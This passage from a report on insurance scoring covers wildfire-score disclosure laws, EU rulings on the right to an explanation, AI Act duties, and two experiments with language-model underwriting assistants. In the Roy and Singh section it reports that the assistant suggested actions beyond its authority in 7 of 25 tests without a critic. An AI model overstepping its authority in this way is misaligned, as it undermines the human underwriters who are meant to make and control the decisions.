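| Scores covered | Those that affect the premium | Those that affect the premium, acceptance or non-renewal |
| Score sent before non-renewal | At least 75 days before | With the non-renewal notice |
| Savings | In dollars, in the owner's notice | Discounts in the notice; amount for each measure on the insurer's website |
| Grounds for appeal | The owner disagrees with the score | The score or discount is inaccurate and the owner has evidence of mitigation |
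| Vendor's model | Open to public inspection, with limits | Trade secret |
| Property | Homes and businesses | Homes, including flats |

Colorado's broader rules close much of the gap that Consumer Watchdog identified, because an insurer that refuses to insure a house based on a score must disclose the score and its main causes. As in California, the insurer has 10 days to acknowledge an appeal and 30 days to decide it, and does not have to reverse a refusal even if the owner wins.

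The grounds for appeal are narrower, however. The law defines a mitigation measure on the property as one demonstrated by a recognized certification, such as the "Wildfire Prepared Home" designation. Read strictly, this would exclude the owner whose house was scored with the wrong slope, because the evidence is a survey map. It might also exclude an owner who has cleared brush but has only photographs as proof. Insurers could accept such appeals anyway, and the commissioner can make rules to clarify the grounds.

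According to CBS Colorado's *New state law aimed at ensuring Colorado homeowners get credit*, insurers that set rates with wildfire scores had until 1 October 2026 to notify homeowners. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that Colorado has issued a bulletin reminding property insurers, including its FAIR Plan, of their duty to send these notices. Carole Walker of the Rocky Mountain Insurance Information Association, a trade group, welcomed the law because it tells people which mitigation matters. The first deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge how Colorado's appeals work.

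### Trade secrets and hazards that no owner can change

Some in the insurance industry have supported disclosure. When California adopted its rule, ZestyAI's chief executive, Attila Toth, praised the department and said transparency about wildfire risk would help keep insurance available, PropertyCasualty360 (2022) reported. The actuarial firm Milliman was more cautious, saying that compliance would take work and that the discounts might leave insurers with inadequate rates. That could happen if a discount exceeds the reduction in losses, but the regulation lets insurers use their own loss data to support the size of each discount.

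Secrecy is a harder problem because a modelling company has a legitimate interest in preventing competitors from copying its formula, and Colorado's law protects that interest. Braue counters that owners have no effective right to appeal unless insurers reveal the facts behind their scores. As with GEICO's credit scores, insurers could answer most of his complaint without publishing the formula, by giving owners the address, the image and its date, and the values recorded for the property. Publishing the formula would instead let outside experts test whether the model predicts fire damage at all.

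In an article reproduced by United Policyholders, a representative of the modelling company Verisk also objected that clearing one plot in a crowded neighbourhood may not reduce the risk much if the neighbour does nothing. The representative explained that the company's FireLine score measures exposure to fire hazard in roughly a quarter of a mile around a property, and that even community efforts do not affect the score unless they are very large. The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2022) describes a widely used score that rested only on fuel, slope and access for fire engines, so an owner can do almost nothing to change it.

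Other modellers disagree about what drives wildfire risk. ZestyAI's *Nearly $1 Trillion in California Homes Labeled "Low Risk"* (2026) argues that it depends on conditions on the property, which regional averages miss. The company compared its scores for 11.8 million properties with federal ratings of whole neighbourhoods. It rated 1.2 million homes as high risk although the federal maps gave them a low rating or none. ZestyAI sells property-level scores, and the disagreement does not show which rating is right. But if competing models disagree this much, an owner has good reason to ask which one the insurer used.

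Amy Bach, who directs the consumer group United Policyholders, conceded in another article on the group's site that owners cannot control drought or wildfire conditions. Supporters of the rule quoted in the article replied that disclosure would still encourage mitigation and help people who are buying, selling or building a home. A buyer can avoid a house on a steep hillside, for example, even if its current owner cannot change the slope. Owners also need the right to correct errors in the recorded details of features they cannot change, such as the wrong slope recorded for the invented house.

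## Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the European right to an explanation

California gives property owners a right to an explanation of one kind of score. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a broader right, which covers significant decisions that software makes about them in any industry. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The leading interpretation of those words is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in case C-203/22.

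### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. The operator said she was not creditworthy enough, based on an automated score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit assessment company. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

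D&B had told CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had sent nothing more. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court.

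That court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B had to give CK at least the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said D&B should also list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score D&B disclosed indicated that CK had very good credit, while the refusal had apparently rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. If so, "equal weighting" described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

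### What counts as meaningful information

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what D&B had to disclose, and the CJEU based its answer on the purpose of the information. A person facing a solely automated decision generally has the right to ask for human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Nobody can use these rights effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the Court recognized "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result.

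The word "actually" rules out both a general leaflet about credit scoring and an accurate account of a calculation other than the one used. The Court held that if the real assessment of CK differed from the one D&B had shown her, D&B had to explain the difference. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation has to be faithful and not merely plausible.

The CJEU held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and that the company cannot use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse for not explaining it. Sending CK the algorithm would not have been enough, because the Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A printout of a boosted pricing model's 200 trees would therefore not count. A short table of rating factors that a customer can multiply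 would probably be acceptable, because the Court objected to complex formulas.

Suppose an insurer's software starts each applicant for life insurance at 100 points and refuses anyone with more than 200. For one applicant it adds 50 points for weight, 100 for blood pressure and 25 for a parent's heart disease, making 275. The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The insurer could tell this applicant that with normal blood pressure the total would have been 175 and it would have offered cover. If a clerk had typed 185 instead of 135, the applicant would then know to check the blood pressure reading.

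The Court suggested this as an option for the Vienna court to consider and did not say that it would always be enough. A counterfactual about blood pressure may not be enough to show which data the insurer used, because it does not reveal that the insurer also counted the parent's illness.

CK can check only part of the explanation. The right of access also entitles her to her own data, including the credit profile that D&B produced for the operator, so she can see the inputs and the result. The Court did not adopt the expert's list of what D&B must give her about the calculation itself. If checking the calculation requires other people's scores, D&B must give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides whether she may see them.

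### Who weighs trade secrets

An Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to that authority or court, which decides how much of it the person receives. According to the GDPR's recitals, protecting secrets should not lead a company to withhold all information.

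This is better than letting D&B judge its own claim, but it is slow. The Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour, and the case still had to go back to Vienna. An applicant who needs life insurance to complete a mortgage can't wait that long. An insurer could avoid much of the delay with a contract like GEICO's, under which the vendor supplies the decisive facts with each score.

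### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". The operator, not D&B, had refused CK. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, shows why D&B could still owe her an explanation. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA declined to disclose how it weighted her data and argued that its clients made the decisions.

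The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, continue or end a contract. TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* stresses the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Any other reading would have left a gap, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank, which had not calculated it, would have been unable to. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played this decisive role.

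As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the Court's judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects. An organization may make automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Because medical information is specially protected, life and health insurers whose software decides on the basis of medical answers also need either the applicant's explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

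### An underwriter who almost always agrees

Both judgments concern credit, but the GDPR also applies to insurers. If an insurer uses software to reject a consumer's application and nobody reviews the decision, the applicant has the same right to an explanation as CK, provided the refusal affects them significantly. The CJEU did not question that losing a €10 phone contract was significant enough, so a refusal of life or motor insurance probably is too, though a small increase in a premium may not be.

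The position is less certain if the tool recommends and an underwriter decides. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads SCHUFA as covering banks even if their staff took part, because the banks followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. By analogy, an underwriter who signs nearly every refusal the tool recommends makes no decision. An insurer could answer that SCHUFA involved two companies, each of which could refer the applicant to the other, whereas an insurer that runs its own tool can explain both the score and the refusal. That difference is real, but it doesn't help an applicant whose underwriter never opened the file. Neither judgment settles the question, so treating such an underwriter as part of an automated process remains an inference.

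The ordinary override rate would not show how often underwriters follow recommended refusals either. Suppose that at each of two insurers a tool recommends accepting 900 applicants and refusing 100, and underwriters overrule it 20 times, an override rate of 2 percent. At the first insurer, all 20 overrides turn refusals into acceptances, so 80 percent of the recommended refusals stand. At the second, all 20 turn acceptances into refusals, so every recommended refusal stands. Only the second insurer resembles the bank in SCHUFA. Insurers should therefore count overrides of recommended refusals separately.

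Even that count will be the same for careful and careless underwriters if the tool is nearly always right. Because the Court set no percentage, a manager could also tell staff to reverse a few refusals each month just to look independent. A record of what the underwriter examined beyond the tool's output, such as the doctor's report, would be better evidence that a person made the decision.

### Life and health insurance under the AI Act

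The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), largely avoids the argument about who really decides by classing many systems as high-risk according to their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing of individuals for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, state that an insurer or vendor cannot escape the classification simply by adding a human reviewer. The Act exempts tools that only prepare for an assessment, but under the draft this exemption does not cover a tool that makes a specific recommendation on a case. Tools that profile people, for instance by predicting their health or behaviour from personal data, are never exempt.

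On that reading, an assistant that recommends refusing a life applicant is high-risk even if an underwriter studies every file. A program that only sorts medical reports into fixed folders might be exempt. Splitting one process into modules that each look harmless would not exempt it, because the European Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences the decision. A life insurer that copied Singh and Bhowmick's design would have to treat its separate steps as one system.

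Motor insurance, home insurance and cover for companies fall outside the high-risk class. So do tools that handle health insurance claims, or that help design life insurance products without assessing individuals. The draft does include long-term care insurance, policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies, and personal pensions. PensionsEurope (2026) objects that the Act's insurance entry never mentions pensions and that guidance cannot add them.

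Actuaries have asked for the Act's high-risk list to be widened in some places and narrowed in others. In *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe asked for it to cover compulsory motor liability insurance, which drivers are legally required to have. The Commission cannot add this through guidelines, because the list is exhaustive and changing it takes a separate legal procedure. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) sets out the association's later requests to exclude transparent methods such as GLMs and mortality tables, and to accept an actuary's sign-off as human oversight. The request about GLMs has some merit, since an applicant can recompute a short rating table. But an actuary's sign-off is a poor substitute for reviewing cases, because the actuary can confirm that blood pressure predicts deaths across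 thousands of policies without ever seeing that a clerk mistyped one applicant's reading.

### Logs, oversight and explanation

Four articles of the European Union's Act matter most for a high-risk underwriting tool.

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether the log includes the underwriter's reasons |
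| 14 | The design must let people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output | Whether anyone must justify an override |
| 26 | The insurer must assign oversight to competent people with authority, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system | How to measure whether oversight works |
| 86 | The insurer must, on request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly harms the applicant | How much detail the explanation needs |

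Article 86 closes much of the gap that SCHUFA leaves, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the underwriter simply approved the tool's recommendation, but they must consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a wholly automated refusal would normally still fall under the GDPR.

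An insurer could satisfy the wording of Articles 12 and 14 with a tool that logs its own output and lets an underwriter reverse it. But if an underwriter refuses an applicant the tool recommended accepting, the main elements of that decision are the underwriter's reasons, and without a record of them the insurer can't give the explanation that Article 86 requires. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a life policy that may last decades. However, the Act requires insurers to keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law, which may mean keeping them longer.

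### The date that applies to insurance

The EU has postponed most of these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline of 2 August. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product. Life and health underwriting is one of the listed high-risk uses, so the December 2027 deadline applies.

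The start date for Article 86 is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte describe the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 14 and 26 but not Article 86. An applicant could therefore argue that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. The insurer would probably reply that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because the postponed Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and this seems the stronger argument.

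Under the European Commission's draft, a system that a financial institution puts into service before the deadline does not have to comply with the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. A life insurer could therefore launch a tool in November 2027 and keep it outside those rules for years, depending largely on whether refitting the model on new data each year counts as a significant change.

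### What EIOPA expects outside the high-risk class

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion is the main guidance for motor, home and commercial insurance. It is addressed to national supervisors and interprets existing insurance law without adding new duties. That law requires insurers to have, for example, an effective system of governance and adequate records. The opinion describes what supervisors should expect these requirements to mean when an insurer uses AI.

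Those expectations rise with the risk, so an insurer should assess how much harm a tool could do and then choose measures to match. Relevant factors include the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data, how far the tool acts on its own and whether the law makes the insurance compulsory. A model that sets premiums for compulsory motor liability cover would need many more measures than a program that sorts incoming post, which would need very few. The opinion therefore partly addresses the actuaries' concern about compulsory cover.

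EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain outcomes meaningfully. They can choose a readable model, use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one, or apply tools such as SHAP if they document the tools' assumptions and limitations. For Shapley values, those assumptions would have to include the reference group. Supervisors and auditors should get a comprehensive account of how the system works. Customers who ask should be told, in simple language, how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

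Some systems, such as those that process text or images, may be impossible to explain fully. If no suitable alternative exists, EIOPA accepts other safeguards, including more human oversight. Oversight is a weak substitute for an explanation, because an underwriter who can't see why a tool recommended a refusal has to assess the application from scratch to find a mistake. Insurers would struggle to justify using this exception for motor premiums, because readable models performed well on the French data.

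The opinion includes an expert group's illustrative list of what records of higher-risk uses might contain. The list includes the reasons for choosing one type of model over another, the code and, for high-impact uses, the training data and random seeds. The seeds fix the chance elements in training, so an examiner could rebuild the same model. The list does not include an underwriter's reasons for overruling the tool in a particular case.

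The human oversight section of EIOPA's opinion deals mostly with responsibilities within the organization. Board members are responsible for the overall use of AI, compliance and audit staff check that it is lawful, actuaries control the systems within their remit, and relevant staff need training. The opinion does not specify when an underwriter should overrule a recommendation. From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors work in this area.

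### Which rules cover which refusal

The table assumes that each tool counts as an AI system and that each refusal affects the applicant significantly.

| Refusal | GDPR explanation (binding now) | AI Act's high-risk duties (binding from December 2027) | EIOPA's opinion (not binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a life applicant without review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Underwriter refuses a life applicant on a tool's advice | Only by inference from SCHUFA | Yes | No |
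| Software refuses a motor applicant without review | Yes | No | Yes |
| Underwriter refuses a motor applicant on a tool's advice | Only by inference from SCHUFA | No | Yes |
| Insurer refuses Maple Street Market, if it is a company | No | No | Yes |

Until December 2027, the AI Act's detailed duties do not apply to tools for life and health underwriting. EIOPA's opinion does not cover these tools either, because it excludes high-risk systems to avoid overlap with the Act. General insurance law and the GDPR still apply.

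The motor applicant whose case an underwriter reviews has the weakest position of the four consumers. The applicant can obtain their own data, including any score the insurer generated about them, and correct a wrong date of birth. EIOPA's opinion expects the insurer to explain the tool's influence on request, but it is addressed to supervisors and an applicant can't sue to enforce it. Their best argument for an explanation under the GDPR is that the underwriter almost always follows the tool. An insurer that makes its underwriters review motor cases properly may therefore reduce its legal duty to explain refusals.

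## Language-model underwriting assistants in two experiments

Some insurers already use language models to prepare cases for their underwriters. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG*, AIG Assist, a tool at the American insurer AIG, reads, ranks and summarizes incoming applications. Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG’s GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes ‘Beyond Expectations’* (2026) reports that AIG has extended it to seven more lines of business. Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026) reports that one subsidiary using it had reached more than 370,000 submissions, a figure that measures volume rather than the quality of decisions. The London-listed insurer Hiscox started in 2024 with renewals of sabotage and terrorism cover. Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2024) explains that Google's Gemini model assesses the risk and the software drafts a priced email to the broker for an underwriter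 to review. Hiscox has since extended the technology to major property, according to its annual report (Hiscox, 2026), and used it to enter the market for small cargo risks, according to its results announcement (Hiscox, 2026). The chief executive's interview in the annual report covers faster responses and lower costs, but not how Hiscox records an underwriter's disagreement with a draft. An underwriter who changes the price before sending the email has overridden the software, so the decision record should include the original draft.

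Two experiments from 2026 give more detail on how well such assistants perform, but the researchers tested them on prepared cases rather than in an insurer's office.

### A critic that checks the draft

Roy and Singh tested their recommendation-only tool in November and December 2025. It uses copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the drafting model and its critic, and revises each draft only once.

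Software converts the application and each passage of the insurer's underwriting manual into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then finds the passages closest to the application and adds them to the drafting model's instructions, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned about insurance in training. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model cite the insurer's own rule, which the underwriter can look up.

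The critic's instructions describe it as a sceptical internal reviewer. It must check every stated fact against the application, look for unsupported assumptions and breaches of the guidelines, and test the draft against at least one hypothetical scenario. It then lists the problems, rates the severity of each, and either approves the draft or asks for a revision.

In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no liquor, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. Without the critic, the model recommended accepting the restaurant at standard rates. The critic detected the conflict, and the revised draft made acceptance conditional on clarifying the alcohol sales and adding liquor liability cover if necessary. A human underwriter had independently spotted the same problem.

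The first draft could have accurately cited the application for "no liquor service". A citation confirms that a document contains a statement, but the statement may be false, and another document may contradict it. When Roy and Singh put contradictions into 30 cases, the drafting model alone detected 13 and the version with the critic detected 27.

The revised draft still doesn't settle how risky the restaurant is. The menu shows that there is a bar, but not how much revenue it brings in. Richardson and colleagues' guidebook excludes restaurants that earn more than half their revenue from alcohol unless they have extra liability cover. To apply such a rule, the underwriter would need sales figures. The decision record should therefore keep both documents, the critic's objection, and any answer from the restaurant.

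In another case, the critic supplied a rule that the draft had left out. A 15-unit apartment building from 1970 had a good loss history, but an inspection report showed that it still had its original wiring. The draft recommended accepting it with a discount. The critic cited the guideline on electrical systems in pre-1980 buildings, and the revision required the owner to update the wiring within a year. The underwriter can check this citation by looking for the requirement in the manual.

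The critic also misses some errors. It is the same model as the drafter and works from the same manual, so the two can easily make the same mistake. In one case, neither fully recognized that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special rule.

### Questioning the rationale by chat

Roy and Singh's interface lets the underwriter question the rationale by chat before deciding. An underwriter handling the restaurant might ask for the source of the draft's statement that the restaurant served no liquor, and whether any other document mentions alcohol. These are good questions because the underwriter can read the pages that the answers point to.

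Questions about the model itself are less useful. If the underwriter asks whether the recommendation would have been the same without the statement about liquor, the model can only predict the answer, and the prediction may be wrong. Deleting the statement and running the case again would give better evidence.

Roy and Singh do not report how often underwriters used the chat, whether it changed any decisions, or whether their audit log includes the conversation. The log should include it, because an underwriter may accept an applicant based on an answer that appears nowhere else in the file.

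### What the critic changed

Roy and Singh compared the tool with and without the critic on 500 cases.

| Measure | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Traceability to sources | 81% | 96% |
| Compliance with guidelines | 95% | 98.5% |
| Cases missing a risk factor | 35% | 12% |
| Risky applicants wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
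| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

Unsupported claims included a monitored alarm system that was not in the application and guidelines that did not exist. Roy and Singh found no invented details serious enough to affect a decision when the critic was used. The critic raised accuracy from 85 to 93 percent in the 150 complex cases, but only from 98 to 99 percent in the 100 simple ones. It added about 26 cents per case, which is very little compared with the cost of one bad policy, so an insurer could reasonably use it on every case that isn't routine.

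The assistant's recommendations were better than its reasons. In 60 cases, the assistant with the critic still missed a risk factor that human underwriters had identified, but only 20 of its recommendations were wrong. At least 40 correct recommendations therefore came with an incomplete account of the risk. An audit that checked only the decisions would miss these omissions, and an applicant who asked for the reasons could get a list that left out an important risk factor.

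Manual files may be worse in this respect. Roy and Singh rate the evidence in them as 62 percent complete, compared with 91 percent for the tool with the critic. They don't explain how they measured completeness, but the difference is large. If it holds in practice, the tool's main benefit might be better records, even where it doesn't improve decisions.

The critic probably also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Roy and Singh used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong, and obtained a p-value of 0.003. That result and the net gain of 20 correct answers imply that about 30 answers improved and about a dozen got worse. The paper does not give this breakdown, and some of the changes could be chance variation between runs, but it does report that 12 percent of the critic's objections were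 false alarms. Because the original draft is sometimes better, underwriters should be able to see it and the objections as well as the revision.

The experiment also tested whether the software would stay within its authority. It suggested actions beyond that authority in 7 of 25 tests without the critic and in none with it. The software can't bind the insurer, because its output format has no field for putting a policy in force, but its recommendations can still read as if someone had already made the decision.

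### Weaknesses in the evidence

These results can't show whether the tool is as good as an underwriter. Roy and Singh treat the decisions that experts agreed on as correct, so their human score is 100 percent by definition. They also give a human benchmark of 98 percent for complex cases, which contradicts the 100 percent score because three errors in the 150 complex cases would lower the overall score to 99.4 percent. For a fair comparison, the researchers would need to have individual underwriters decide the cases alone, then score their decisions against the panel's in the same way as the software's.

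The expert panel could also be wrong. Nobody followed the policies to see which ones led to claims, so "correct" means only that the recommendation matched the panel's opinion. Roy and Singh acknowledge this and describe their figures as an upper bound on performance in practice, because real applications are messier than curated ones.

Some of the reported percentages don't fit a sample of 500 cases. Unsupported claims in 56 cases would be 11.2 percent and in 57 cases 11.4 percent, so no whole number of cases gives the reported 11.3 percent. No whole number gives the 98.5 percent reported for guideline compliance either. Roy and Singh may have averaged several reviewers' counts or left out some cases, but they mention neither. They also label their confidence intervals as Wilson intervals, which are lopsided for proportions this close to 100 percent, but the printed ones are symmetrical.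 For 96 percent of 500 cases, the Wilson method gives about 93.9 to 97.4 percent instead of their 94.2 to 97.8. These errors are too small to overturn the findings, but readers can't recalculate the figures because the paper doesn't include results for each case.

The override rate is a more serious omission, because Roy and Singh list it as one of their measures but never report it. They give the time underwriters spent reviewing and adjusting the tool's output, 5 to 10 minutes per case, but not how many of the 20 wrong recommendations the underwriters caught. They claim reviewers easily spotted and corrected the few remaining conflicts with the guidelines, but they give no count. Roy and Singh had the experts' answers, so they could also have counted how many overrides corrected a mistake and how many introduced one.

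### Checking the source of the cases

Roy and Singh took their 500 cases from a dataset by Snorkel AI, an American company that makes data for training and testing AI systems. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company built its underwriting benchmark. Its account differs from Roy and Singh's in several ways.

| | Roy and Singh's description | Snorkel AI's description |
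|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Appetite checks, coverage reviews, policy comparisons, risk assessments, premium calculations, compliance checks | Appetite checks, other products to offer, small-business status, industry code, policy limits, deductibles |
| Information about the applicant | Cases include a menu, an inspection report and a loss history | Name, operations, employees, revenue, payroll, vehicles, basic property description, location |
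| Correct answers | Experts' decisions and rationales | Answers generated from rules |

An appetite check determines whether an applicant is the kind of business the insurer wants to cover. It is the only one of Snorkel AI's six tasks that resembles a decision to accept or decline. Roy and Singh say the dataset has about 1,000 conversations. If the six tasks were equally common, about 170 would be appetite checks, far fewer than the 500 cases in the experiment.

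The restaurant and the apartment building can't have come from these inputs unchanged, because the inputs include no menus or inspection reports. Roy and Singh may have added documents and asked their own experts to decide the cases, or the released dataset may differ from the benchmark. But they describe no such additions outside their stress tests, so it is unclear which decisions the 96 percent refers to.

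Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025) describes a benchmark built around a fictional insurer, All National Insurance, whose junior underwriters ask an assistant for help. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the profiles of 3,000 fictional applicants and also played the underwriter, with instructions to reveal no more than two facts at a time so that the assistant had to ask questions. Chartered underwriters helped design the rules and judged whether the tasks were realistic, but they did not decide each application as they would at work. They accepted 55 percent of the tasks as realistic in the first round and 88 percent after revisions.

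Snorkel AI reported that in 2025 the models in the benchmark averaged 78 percent on deductibles but 62 percent on appetite checks. Deductibles were easier because the guidelines contained a default that usually applied. Appetite checks needed several steps and more questions to the underwriter.

Dsouza and colleagues also found that two smaller OpenAI models, when asked what other cover to offer, recommended products that weren't in the guidelines in 58 to 66 percent of their answers. Many insurers sell these products, but All National Insurance did not. An experienced underwriter might well overlook such a mistake because the recommendation would be sensible at another company. This is a good reason to require citations from the insurer's own manual, since no passage there could support the recommendation.

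The models were also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Roy and Singh used, was right in 90.3 percent of 300 tasks according to one table, though the text gives 88.3 percent. When Dsouza and colleagues ran the tasks up to four times and counted only those the model got right every time, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 fell by roughly 20 percent. An applicant could therefore receive different recommendations from the same facts. Roy and Singh don't report repeated runs, so it is unclear from their 96 percent result how often this would happen with a critic.

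### Applications with a missing fact

Richardson and colleagues, who wrote the Maple Street Market cases, tested whether software can detect when it has too little information to decide. A language model generated a 143-page guidebook for a fictional insurer, with rules for 127 types of business. For each type, the researchers created five applications, 635 in total. The first meets every rule, the second openly breaks a rule, and the third requires combining facts before applying the rule. The fourth lacks a decisive fact that outside data supply, and the fifth lacks one that no source supplies. Human reviewers checked that the data, the correct decisions and the reasons for them were consistent.

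One example repeats the Maple Street Market calculation with 14,000 square feet. Half of that, 7,000 square feet, is grocery space. The limit is 5,000, so the correct decision is to reject.

The researchers compared three designs. The simplest gives a single model the application and a fixed set of guidebook text. Another retrieves the guidebook passages closest to the description of the business. The most elaborate works in stages. The first accepts or rejects clear cases and passes on the rest. The next identifies what information is missing and searches the guidebook or outside data for it. Another does any calculation, such as 14,000 × 0.5 = 7,000 for the grocery, and returns the case for a final decision. If the decisive fact is still missing, the software refers the case to a person.

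With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the single model was right in 77.6 percent of cases, the version with retrieval in 76.9 percent and the staged process in 86.5 percent. Their results for each type of application, converted into numbers of wrong decisions, are as follows.

| Application (127 of each) | Single model | With retrieval | Staged process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Openly breaks a rule | 20 | 21 | 23 |
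| Requires combining facts | 38 | 43 | 28 |
| Missing fact, outside data supply it | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Missing fact, no source supplies it | 55 | 59 | 20 |
| All 635 | 142 | 147 | 86 |

Retrieval alone didn't help. A search based on the description of the business can find the 5,000-square-foot limit, but the model still has to identify the grocery area as the figure it needs and calculate it from two other facts. An insurer shouldn't expect better decisions just from adding search to a language model.

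The staged process made 56 fewer mistakes than the single model. Cases where no source supplied the decisive fact accounted for 35 of that difference, so most of the advantage came from correctly referring these cases. The process was right in 84.3 percent of the 127 such cases, but it accepted or rejected the applicant in the other 20. If an insurer used it for straight-through decisions, no person would see those 20. The published totals don't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections.

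The staged process did slightly worse than the single model when an application openly broke a rule. Some of its 23 errors may have been unnecessary referrals, which only take extra time. A coded rule like those Singh and Bhowmick use would catch every open violation, as long as the relevant fact is in a fixed field. Richardson and colleagues agree that rules and language models work best together, with the model extracting facts from messy text and the rule engine applying thresholds.

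### Right decisions without the decisive fact

The single model had no access to outside data, yet it was right in 102 of the 127 cases in which only outside data contained the decisive fact. These correct decisions may have been guesses or based on hints in the applications, but they cannot have been based on the missing fact.

The mix of correct answers made guessing easier. After the reviewers' corrections, the right decision was to accept in 127 cases, reject in 345 and refer in 163, so a program that rejected everyone would score 54.3 percent. The 127 applications that meet every rule also seem to account for all the acceptances. If so, the final test contains no case like the version of Maple Street Market that qualifies once the software looks up its floor area. A tool that avoided accepting complicated applications would do well, and the experiment could not show how many good applicants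 it turned away. To find out, the researchers would need to add incomplete applications that deserve acceptance.

### Newer models

The staged process mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, scored 73.4 percent on its own and 85.1 percent with the staged process, which was higher than GPT-5.2 scored on its own. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5.2 raised the single-model score by about four points but the staged score by only about one.

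OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since both experiments. *SnorkelUnderwrite*, Snorkel AI's ranking of models on its own benchmark, lists GPT-5.4 at 91 percent and GPT-5 at 83.3 percent. Current models would probably also do better than GPT-5.2 on Richardson and colleagues' applications, and they might gain less from the extra stages. But a newer model won't necessarily refer the right cases.

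The insurer can check this with little effort, because Richardson and colleagues have published the applications, the guidebook and their code. The staged process took 4.72 seconds per application, so running all 635 would take about 50 minutes. The insurer should then add its own cases, because a newer model may have seen the published answers in training and the insurer's real guidebook will contain exceptions that the fictional one lacks.

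### Why a similar rationale can be wrong

Richardson and colleagues also scored the written reasons. Software converted each rationale and the reference answer into lists of numbers, a and b, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The average score was 0.709 for the single model, 0.741 with retrieval and 0.779 for the staged process.

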